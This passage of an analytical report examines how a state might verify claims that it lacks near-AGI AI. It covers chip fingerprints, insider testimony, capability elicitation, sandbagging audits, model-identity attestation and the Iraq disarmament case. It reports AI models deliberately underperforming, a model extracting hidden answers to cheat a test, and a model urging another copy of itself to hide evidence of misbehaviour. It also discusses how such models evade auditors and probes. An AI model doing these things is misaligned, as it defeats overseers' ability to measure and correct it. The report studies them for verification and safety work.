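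The test matches DeepSeek-V3 to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes both the H800 and the H100, so it can't show whether DeepSeek used the chips it named. A separate calculation from the model's size and amount of training data gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 DeepSeek stated. This makes the company's account of the run credible, although outsiders depend on DeepSeek for the amount of data. The calculation doesn't show how many other chips the company had, and SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 remains an estimate.

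The same test found signs of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China, in DeepSeek's V4 models of April 2026. The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* had already reported in February that, according to an unnamed American official, DeepSeek trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of this, and declined to say how the government knew. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* presents the fingerprint finding as an allegation. Unemployment Labs says the evidence doesn't establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. The test identifies only the chips that created the starting values, so a developer could now hide its hardware by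 generating those values on a different chip.

If a verifier sees an unexpectedly strong model from a country that seems to have few chips, the country may have better methods or hidden chips. Better methods would mean the verifier has set its compute limit too high, and hidden chips would mean its count of the country's chips is wrong. Either should make the verifier more suspicious of the country's claim to be far from AGI. The country could settle the question for that model by handing over the model's weights, data and training records, but these would not account for chips used on other work.

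### Models that the public has not seen

A company may have a better model than the best one it has released. In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. That month, OpenAI also published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased mathematics model. Mathematicians can check the results but cannot use the model. These companies chose to reveal that the models existed, which a state that feared sabotage would probably not do.

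Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their leading models, so American analysts can study them unusually closely. But a published model does not show whether the company has a better one. When the American official spoke about DeepSeek on 23 February, the company was expected to release its new model within days. If the official meant V4, which came out in April, the American government knew about it for over a month before the public could use it. This looks more like a delayed release than a decision to withhold the model, so it is a weaker example than the American ones.

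Released models can occasionally reveal something about unreleased ones. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published a coding model called Kimi K2.7-Code six weeks before its flagship Kimi K3. Unemployment Labs found that most of the coding model dated from the company's Hopper period, but a small part matched Blackwell. An analyst with this test at the time could have learned that Moonshot had newer chips before it released its first model built entirely on them.

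The prover's declaration should list every model above an agreed size, including those that only its own staff use. The verifier can compare this list with the computing logs. If the logs contain a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that matches no declared model, the prover has to explain what happened to the weights. This check works only for runs on declared chips, so the verifier needs evidence from people about runs on undeclared ones.

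### What insiders and records can show

Scher's paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on certain AI research. He had in mind a treaty that halts work on superintelligence, but several of the mechanisms would also help a state support its claim that it has no near-AGI capability. Some could reveal an undeclared project, and others could show that a declared laboratory is doing the work it says it is doing.

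Whistleblowers are among the few sources that could expose a project in an unknown building. Scher suggests secure channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards like those of the SEC, the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A lying prover would take a serious risk by protecting such a channel, much greater than an honest one would, so the offer itself would be some evidence of honesty.

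Silence on the channel would also be evidence against a secret project, and the more people such a project needed, the stronger that evidence would be. Patel and his colleagues put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 in January 2025. Suppose a secret project of this size ran for a year, and each member independently had a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody would report it is 0.99^150, or about 22%, so a year of silence would lower a suspicion of 20% to about 5%. A real intelligence service would choose loyal people, watch them closely and tell most of them little, so silence would be more likely than this and would lower the suspicion less.

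Interviews let the verifier approach people who would never come forward. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide are relevant to frontier research, few enough to make selective interviews practical. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a researcher with something to disclose would be unlikely to do so in front of a government official. Interviews may be more useful for checking facts than for prompting disclosures. For example, the verifier could ask why a well-known specialist stopped publishing and who has employed her since. Scher also mentions polygraphs, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

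Research records are better suited to declared laboratories. Scientists need notes, code and results to build on earlier work, so a real program leaves extensive records. These would also show how efficient the laboratory's methods are, which the verifier cannot learn any other way. Developers routinely plot how a model's error falls as they add computing. The verifier could use these plots to estimate the efficiency factor instead of choosing one between 1 and 60. If the best declared method were twice as efficient as the published ones, the same hidden project would need 40,000 chips instead of 80,000. The estimate would not cover a secret team with its own methods.

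A prover will hesitate to open these records because, unlike a chip count, they could reveal a better algorithm that a rival can use. To protect such secrets, Scher would have an AI inspector, like those Hendrycks and his co-authors imagined, read experiment logs and research documents as well as code. The verifier would have to be sure that it had received the right code and that nobody had tricked the AI inspector or trained it to overlook things. Similar tools are already common for finding bugs, but they do not yet work as neutral inspectors between hostile states.

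Scher particularly emphasizes reviewing the code of large training runs for undeclared methods. This could catch a small hidden laboratory that makes a discovery and wants to apply it on a declared cluster. It would not help against a project that also has enough hidden chips for the final run. He also suggests having several employees from different divisions sign statements that no forbidden work is under way. This would take few resources but would not stop a competent adversary.

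A verifier without access to the code could watch for declared models that improve faster than their known resources explain. Ho and his co-authors simulated this with invented data. Their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but on average it also raised an alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed, so an alarm could justify further questions but not an accusation.

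### Evaluators inside the companies

Resident auditors could see much more than occasional visitors. Since 1978, the American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant, and Scher proposes something similar for AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI took a step in this direction in September 2026, when they promised to let outside evaluators work inside their organisations.

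Close access during the 11-week review of Anthropic, mentioned earlier, let METR estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. This would have been very hard to do from released models alone. A METR employee describes the limits of such work in an essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. For its Frontier Risk Report on four AI companies, METR had to explain how each question related to the risk of losing control of AI, and it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had told METR.

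In METR's first embedded exercise, one employee worked for three weeks under secrecy so strict that he could not tell his own manager how it was going. He recalls a friend's comparison with someone who must check a building's security without seeing the blueprints, and can only ask the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

These arrangements can inform the public about risks at companies that cooperate, but a foreign government would also want a say in choosing the evaluators, an assessment of how close the company is to AGI, and an assurance that the company had not redacted a crucial finding. A favourable report from the other side's evaluators might not persuade Washington or Beijing. Mixed teams would help, but they would also give each side's experts a close look at the other's methods.

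AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would accept that drawback. It proposes total research transparency, in which nearly anything one AI researcher can see, such as training code or model designs, would be open to all the others, and outsiders could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected. The METR employee thinks this would make rules almost trivial to verify, since anyone could look. It would also eliminate much of the companies' intellectual property and a large part of the American lead, so the employee expects a more limited system of auditing.

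### When AI does the research

Most of this evidence depends on people with inside knowledge, and there could be fewer of them as companies try to have AI do more of their research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty enters into force. If AI agents allowed 15 people to do the work of the 150 in the earlier example, the chance that nobody would report the project in a year would rise from 22% to 86%. A year without a report would then lower a rival's estimate of the chance that a project exists from 20% to only 18%. Interviewers would also have fewer insiders to find, and a government could more easily select and watch those who remained.

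Automation also makes some checks easier, because AI agents running on declared chips produce text and code that software can scan for signs of forbidden research. Such monitoring raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveilling scientists. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so Scher thinks monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster. Users might also disguise their requests.

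METR found that AI at Anthropic still cannot carry out the essential stages of training without people. While that remains true, a secret project needs rare experts as well as chips, so testimony from insiders is worth collecting. This testimony will become less valuable as models improve, and a verifier should discount it sooner than public progress suggests, because the prover may already be using a better research model than any it has released. Once a model can do the work alone, a covert project would need little more than hidden chips and a copy of that model, which it could steal.

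## Testing models for abilities that their scores do not show

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing does not show that it can't, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, while a state that claims to be far from AGI needs an upper bound. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes the same imbalance for dangerous abilities.

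A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model solved the problems without the answers. A model that was trained on the answers, or that finds them in the test software, will score above its real ability.

Test results can put an upper bound on a model's success rate, but only for the model as the testers ran it, with their prompts, tools and time allowance. Suppose a model fails all 50 tasks in a test. If its true success rate on such tasks were 5.8% or more, it would have had at most a 5% chance of failing them all. With 100 tasks, the 5.8% limit falls to 3%. More skilful testers might get much better results from the same model. The model might also be underperforming on purpose, or the prover might have submitted it in place of a stronger one.

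### How honest testers underestimate a model

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance. Testers can reword the prompt, supply tools such as a web browser, allow more time or more attempts, or train the model further on similar tasks. The number of attempts alone can change the result greatly. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts.

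A model's score also depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model its task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published both scores on the same day in September 2026. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to also keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long histories.

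| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A tester who used the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5%. That run cost about $38,000, which is $12,000 more than the run that reached 62.7%, so high spending does not prove that a tester tried hard. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it puts every company's model under the same conditions, but the resulting scores are not upper bounds on what the models can do. 62.7% would have been a very poor upper bound, and 99.9% is not one either, because the model has reached the top of the scale and the test contains nothing harder. To support a claim that a model lacks an ability, a test needs tasks that the model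 still fails in its best configuration.

OpenAI had discovered the effect of these settings two months earlier, as it explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers did not understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew long. When they changed both settings, the score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI investigated because it wanted a higher score, a motive that a prover wanting a low score would not have.

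Outsiders may also find better settings than the developer did. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score from an official 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's measurements.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026) measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

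| How METR counted the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

State A declared that it had no system that completes half of all tasks that take an expert 16 hours or more. If A owned GPT-5.6 Sol, it could cite the 11.3-hour figure in its defence, and its rival could cite the other two. Even the 11.3-hour figure would be weak support, because its interval extends to 40 hours. METR does not call any of the three figures a robust measurement.

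METR nevertheless concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. This is reasonable when a company cooperates, but a rival government could not rely on the same evidence, because the prover would have supplied the other results and a trend in public models cannot rule out a secret exception.

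Counting cheats as failures gives the safest lower bound on the model's ability. For an upper bound, the verifier should repair the faulty tasks and rerun them, and treat any cheat on a task that has not been repaired as a possible success.

### Detecting models that hold back

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. By December 2025, Taylor, Black and colleagues judged in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that leading models already had many of the abilities that sandbagging requires. Sandbagging is difficult to detect because auditors have to compare a model's score with its true capability, which they may not know (*Propensities Please*, 2026).

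Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model withholds ability on a test. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged on some tests and three that were honest. A second team of three or four auditors had to identify which were which. The auditors received the weights, the test transcripts and a weaker model that they knew was honest. They had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, then another 80 in which they could train them. The table shows the auditors' estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

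| Model | Truth | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Withheld ability on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Withheld ability on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two of the five in the second. Tossing a coin would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. In the first phase, they suspected all three honest models and said they were confident that Cedar was the only one fit for release. The rules rewarded confident verdicts, so the auditors were probably less certain than they claimed.

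A verifier would care most about the models the auditors cleared. They cleared Cedar in the first phase and Oak and Maple in the second, but Cedar and Oak were sandbagging. Taylor and his co-authors warn that there were too few models to give reliable error rates. Still, such a verdict would give a rival little reason to lower its suspicion. The auditors had done better in an easier trial game, where they caught one of two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other and raised no false alarms.

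The auditors raised a false alarm on Yew, a copy of their own reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The layers made Yew look larger than it was, so the auditors expected it to do better and grew suspicious when it did not. An honest state whose engineers had spent a lot of computing power on a mediocre model would face the same suspicion.

Some of the auditors' methods worked much better than others. The auditors found nothing incriminating in Cedar's transcripts, and the automated tools flagged harmless quirks in the honest models as deceit. Changing the prompts raised the scores of honest and dishonest models alike. Probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, did point to Cedar in the first phase, but they also gave false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on them.

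Training the model on one correct worked example from the test was the most effective method, and it restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. The auditors did not have time to try it on the hacking challenges where Oak was sandbagging, but a later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points. The same training also raised the score of Baobab, which was not sandbagging, by 10 points on a science test, so a rise does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

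Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. That suits a verifier, which needs to know what the model can do but doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging. If the verifier trains every model and records the higher of its scores before and after training, a model that improves but wasn't sandbagging raises the prover's recorded score by a few points and doesn't lead to an accusation.

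The method needs a correct example of the task, and Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to write one for open-ended work such as research. Such work would best show whether a system is close to AGI. Training on one kind of task also failed to reveal what Oak was withholding on another, so auditors have to train the model on every kind of task that the claim covers. A model that holds back because of its own goals may also be harder to unlock than the models in this experiment.

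When no examples exist, testers can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that succeed. Clymer and his co-authors rated a failure to raise the score this way as weaker evidence of inability. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that such training can fail to draw out an ability if the model resists it.

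Research in 2026 has not produced a detector that a rival could rely on alone. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews the field and reports that probes vary between models and generalise poorly across types of deception. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) identifies a warning sign in multiple-choice tests, but advises against using it as the only indicator without further validation. Another technique adds random noise to the weights, which can disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. When Taylor's team tried this after the game, the best score rose by an average of 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% on tasks where they were not. With a difference that small, testers would be unsure whether many models were sandbagging.

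### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently than it does in actual use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR could see this partly because OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that this conduct was so easy to see, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. A future model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, since it might have learned to hide them. METR says a conventional test before release cannot settle whether a model has done so, because testers would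 need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The same applies to a low score. The verifier should ask for the model's raw reasoning, and for training records that show whether the developer penalised the model for the content of that reasoning, since this could teach it to conceal its intentions. Reasoning that shows no sign of deliberate underperformance would still be weak evidence, as the auditors' experience with Cedar shows.

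A better check is to compare a model's test score with its ordinary work. If a model scores a time horizon of three hours, but the developer's logs show that it regularly finishes jobs that take an engineer two days, the test has understated its ability. The verifier would have to match these logs against the computing records. The comparison works only for models that the prover's staff use.

### Confirming which model the auditors tested

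Auditors might draw out everything a model can do and still learn little about what the state has, if the state gave them its second-best model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol over the internet through OpenAI's interface. This protects the weights, but a tester sees only the answers and cannot tell which model produced them. That may be acceptable when the developer is cooperative and has a reputation to protect, but a hostile state could connect the auditors to a weaker model.

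The verifier can tie a tested model to a declared training run with a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. The prover hashes each copy of the model saved during training, and the verifier repeats parts of the run, as described earlier, to confirm that the run produced those copies. At the test, the verifier checks that the hash of the model on the machine matches the hash of the final copy.

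The records have to cover every stage of training, since the model changes after pretraining, as well as any add-ons. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the base model together with its adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. If the prover removed an adapter that made the model better at research, the hash would no longer match.

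*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as half of the problem. The other half is to confirm the test result without exposing the weights to the verifier or the questions to the prover. The paper describes hardware that can do this, called a trusted execution environment. Each side encrypts its data and releases it only to a program that both have inspected. The chip runs the program and adds a digital signature confirming that the result came from that program. The prover limits leaks by insisting that the program output very little information, for example only "pass" or "fail".

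*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the idea to safety tests. The chip's signed statement links the hashes of the model and the test to a single overall result. The protocol can also run a compressed version of the model, which stores each weight less precisely and may do slightly worse than the original. According to *Attestable Audit* (2026), Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips can support such a test. In that paper's design, the software that loads the secret weights is open source, so the verifier can read the code that calculates the hash.

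The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. The participants were on friendly terms, and Baker and his co-authors expect that attackers could break into current versions of the hardware. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a paper on bank supervision, explains that anyone who accepts such a result has to trust the chip's manufacturer. This would be politically difficult in a reciprocal arrangement between the United States and China, because Beijing would have to trust Nvidia or Washington would have to trust Huawei.

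Zero-knowledge proofs, introduced in the section on computing power, avoid this problem because they rely on mathematics. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports that a computer can produce one in less than a second for a small model that works on tables of data. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that proofs for language models with tens of billions of weights still require too much computation to be practical.

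Baker and his co-authors also propose small computing clusters that both sides secure physically, much like the shared datacentre in Harack's scheme. The prover would bring its model weights and the verifier would bring its tests. This requires less trust in the chip's security features, but someone would have to build the clusters and both sides would have to vet them.

| Method | What the rival has to trust | Readiness |
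|---|---|---|
| Testing over the internet | The prover's word about which model is answering | In routine use |
| Secure hardware with hashes | The chipmaker, and the chip's resistance to tampering | Works in friendly pilots, but probably not secure against a state |
| Jointly guarded cluster | Its own guards and its inspection of the equipment | Proposed, with the technical parts still under research |
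| Repeating parts of the training | The machine that does the checking | Works between parties that trust each other |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software | Works for small models only |

These methods establish which model the auditors tested, but the prover may have a better one. The verifier can reduce this risk by choosing the models itself from the full declared list, starting with the largest recent training runs. It can also compare each model's score with what other developers achieve using the same amount of computing power. A model that scores much lower might be poorly engineered or sandbagging, or the prover might have kept a better version. The auditors' mistake about Yew shows that verifiers should investigate a low score before drawing a conclusion.

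### From failed tests to a claim of inability

AI developers already claim that their models lack certain abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Developers usually support such a claim with an inability argument, which often forms part of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses an inability argument in its sketch of a possible early safety case for a current AI system.

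Clymer and his co-authors start with the outcome they want to rule out and list the ways an AI system could cause it. They then choose proxy tasks that are safe to test and that any system capable of causing the outcome should be able to do. State A could argue, for example, that a system able to run AI research by itself would have to manage software projects that take an expert 16 hours, so if its models fail at those projects, they cannot run the research. This argument does not hold if a system could do AI research without managing such projects.

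The next step is elicitation. Clymer and his co-authors would have people do the proxy tasks, then train the model on their work. The developer also has to argue that this training would have revealed the ability if the model had it. They regard this as the least understood step. There might be too few examples, or the model might only be able to do the task in a different way from the people who demonstrated it.

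Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set a high standard for this work with a template for arguing that a model cannot help attackers hack computer systems. For the most capable attackers, they want evaluators to refine the prompts, tools and training data over several rounds, stopping only when they see no more avoidable failures and further effort adds little. Independent reviewers should then be able to read the full record.

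The developer then adds a margin, because somebody will eventually get more out of the model than the testers did. Clymer and his co-authors suggest testing easier versions of the dangerous task to see how far the model is from doing the full task. Suppose the two sides allow for the 2.3-fold uncertainty in human completion times and for better elicitation that could double the horizon. State A's best model would then need a measured horizon below 16 / (2.3 × 2), or about 3.5 hours, to support the claim that it cannot do 16-hour tasks. The factor of two is only an illustration. OpenAI nearly tripled a score on puzzle games by changing the two settings, although such scores do not translate directly into hours.

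If the models fail the proxy tasks by this margin, the developer concludes that they cannot cause the dangerous outcome. This conclusion holds only for a limited time, because new tools can make an old model more capable.

The inability argument gets weaker as models improve. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A claim that the model could not do 16-hour tasks would have had a wide margin. For GPT-5.6 Sol, even the lowest of METR's three estimates had a range extending past 16 hours. Clymer and his co-authors expected this, noting that AI able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the abilities that the argument has to deny. The argument therefore works best for a state that is far behind.

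A developer that wants a low score can undermine most of these steps. Goemans and his co-authors warn that commercial pressure alone may tempt evaluators to choose tasks on which the system does badly. A prover that fears an attack has a much stronger motive to do so. It can also stop the elicitation early or withhold its best settings. According to the template, some states may have better training data than the evaluators. The evaluators' own training may therefore fall short of what the prover could achieve.

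The margin does not protect against a model that deliberately underperforms. If a model with a 12-hour time horizon performs as if its horizon were two hours, the margin looks six times larger than it is. Independent reviewers don't solve the problem if they read only what the developer chose to record. But inferring inability from failed tasks does not depend on anyone's motives, and the argument can still work if the verifier chooses the tasks, elicits the model's abilities and measures the results.

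### A test protocol that a rival might accept

The two sides would have to agree on the rules before the auditors saw any model. The following protocol is an illustration, and its numbers are starting points for negotiation.

The auditors should work on a jointly guarded cluster, with the weights of every model they select. They need permission to train the models and read their raw reasoning. They also need a version that does not refuse requests, because a refusal and a failure look the same in the score. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one. The prover should hand over the harness, settings and training examples that its own staff use. The test would be void if later evidence showed that the prover's engineers had been getting better results with a concealed setup.

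This access conflicts with secrecy. A fixed test that outputs one word is safest for the prover, but good elicitation depends on skilled people who can watch the model fail and try something else. Baker and his co-authors acknowledge that testing by people makes confidentiality harder and mention AI agents as an alternative. The protocol could have two stages. First, the auditors would experiment freely inside the guarded building and take no notes out. Then the cluster would run a fixed test and release only the number of tasks the model completed.

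The verifier's own team should try to draw out any hidden abilities in the prover's models, with the prover's engineers on hand to answer questions. A neutral laboratory could first test the auditors' skill on practice models whose hidden abilities it knows. Taylor and colleagues have published their practice models, though a formal test would need new ones. If the auditors drew out the full ability of all 20 models in a practice set, the verifier could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 14% of similar ones. The miss rate on the prover's models might be higher, because those models may not resemble the practice set. The auditors would have to keep their methods confidential. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that such knowledge could also help someone with bad intentions.

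**Secret tasks.** Both sides would agree on the types of task and see practice examples, but only the verifier would know the final test questions. It would fix them in advance with a digital seal. After the test, it would show a few randomly chosen questions to a neutral panel, which could confirm that they were fair and matched the agreed types.

Sixty tasks would be enough to tell a weak system from one at the limit of State A's declaration. A system with a true success rate of 50% has about a 0.7% chance of completing 20 or fewer of them, if its results on different tasks are independent, so a score of 20 or less would be a reasonable pass mark. Preparing the tasks would take a lot of expert time. At 16 hours each, one expert needs 960 hours to attempt all 60, and a reliable estimate of the human time requires several experts.

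The auditors in the sandbagging experiment had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours each, and they missed Oak partly because time ran out. A budget of a thousand hours per model would let a team of six work for about a month. The computing budget could be 0.1% of what the prover used to train the model, which for a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy about 1,000 H100-equivalents for a month. Developers may use far more compute than this on the later stages of training, so the margin would have to allow for the ability that the prover could still add through further training. Running the tests is cheap by comparison. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $360,000 in total.

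The auditors must be free to report the agreed results without the prover's approval. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet this condition, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

**Stopping rule.** Without a stopping rule, the verifier could always ask for another week, and the prover could always say that the auditors had done enough. The auditors could carry out elicitation in rounds of 100 person-hours and score the model on the practice tasks after each round. They would stop once two rounds in a row had added less than two percentage points to the score, and then run the secret test. If the model crossed the limit at any time, testing would stop and State A would have to withdraw its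 claim. If the budget ran out while the score was still rising, the result would be inconclusive, and the prover could either pay for more rounds or accept that the test had not helped its case.

The score would also level off if none of the methods the auditors knew worked on the model. A plateau should therefore count as evidence of the model's limits only if the same methods, within the same budget, had unlocked the practice models.

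## Cases in which states had to prove the absence of weapons

No state has yet had to convince a rival that it lacks a near-AGI system, but several have had to show that they lacked nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Iraq and South Africa both destroyed their weapons in secret and eventually told the truth about it. Other governments came to believe South Africa, but the United States did not believe Iraq and invaded it.

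### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear programs and its long-range missiles, and to destroy them under supervision. Sanctions on Iraqi oil would stay until it complied. Iraq declared some weapons and hid others. That summer, Saddam Hussein changed his mind and ordered what remained destroyed. According to War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap*, he did not preserve the documents that could have proved the destruction to the inspectors.

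The inspectors had to work out how much weaponry Iraq had possessed and how much it had destroyed, using rubble and incomplete papers. They did best where a foreign supplier had kept records. The Soviet Union had sold Iraq 819 Scud missiles, and the inspectors accounted for 817. But Iraq had made its own nerve agents and anthrax, so it held the only records of the quantities. New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq* credits the inspectors with finding the outlawed weapons and overseeing their destruction by 1997, but at the time the inspectors could not be sure that nothing was left.

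In August 1995, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over hundreds of thousands of pages and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. This was its fullest disclosure so far, but because it proved the earlier declarations false, it convinced inspectors and American leaders that there was more to find. Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons, which was essentially true.

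Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Saddam's regime had no good option, because further revelations and continued denial both made it unlikely that the sanctions would end. Saddam also had trouble getting his officials to carry out his policy. According to the Belfer Center's summary of her research, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, they went on acting as if they had something to hide even after he ordered full cooperation in August 1995. An official who had lied to inspectors for years could expect trouble for contradicting himself, and might doubt that the new order was sincere.

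Saddam also saw openness as a personal danger. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argued in 2018 that concern for the regime's security shaped how Iraq treated the inspectors. The secret agencies that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam, so inspectors who searched their offices for weapons documents could learn where he slept and who guarded him. The regime believed that Washington would use this knowledge to overthrow it. The fear was reasonable, because American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on Iraq.

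Fear for Saddam's life gave an unarmed Iraq almost as much reason to obstruct inspectors as an armed one. Suppose a government puts the chance of hidden weapons at 50%, and expects an armed Iraq to obstruct inspectors 90% of the time and an unarmed Iraq 10% of the time. Obstruction then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the government's estimate to 90%. If that fear would lead even an unarmed Iraq to obstruct 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and the estimate should rise only to 60%.

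The inspectors left in December 1998 and returned in November 2002, under threat of war. On 7 December, Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, in which it claimed to have no banned weapons left. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, told the Security Council in January that most of the declaration reprinted earlier documents and that it seemed to contain no new evidence on the open questions. One of these questions was how many chemical bombs Iraq had used between 1983 and 1988. Iraq had declared 19,500, but an Iraqi air force document indicated that it had dropped 13,000. The other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix warned the Council not to assume that this material still existed, but he could not rule that out.

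In under four months, his teams carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, reported in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Iraq also began digging up the remains of bombs it had destroyed in 1991, and offered to test the soil where it had poured away anthrax and the nerve agent VX. This was better evidence than the 12,000-page declaration, but the invasion began on 20 March.

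Even Iraq's sincere attempts to comply looked suspicious. Kevin Woods and colleagues, who studied captured Iraqi records for the American military, describe an intercepted conversation in which two commanders discussed removing the words "nerve agents" from their wireless instructions. American analysts took this as a sign of concealment, but the captured records suggest the regime was trying to make sure it complied.

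After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group could search the country without anyone's permission. In its 2004 report, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and had no militarily significant stockpile left. It also found that Saddam wanted to rebuild some weapons capabilities once sanctions ended, so the inspectors had had good reason to ask about his future plans even though the stocks were gone.

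An account in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) suggests that Saddam thought the United States must know the true state of his weapons programs. He also had reasons to keep his neighbours uncertain about them, as described earlier. A state that overestimates its rival's intelligence services may put too little effort into supplying its own evidence.

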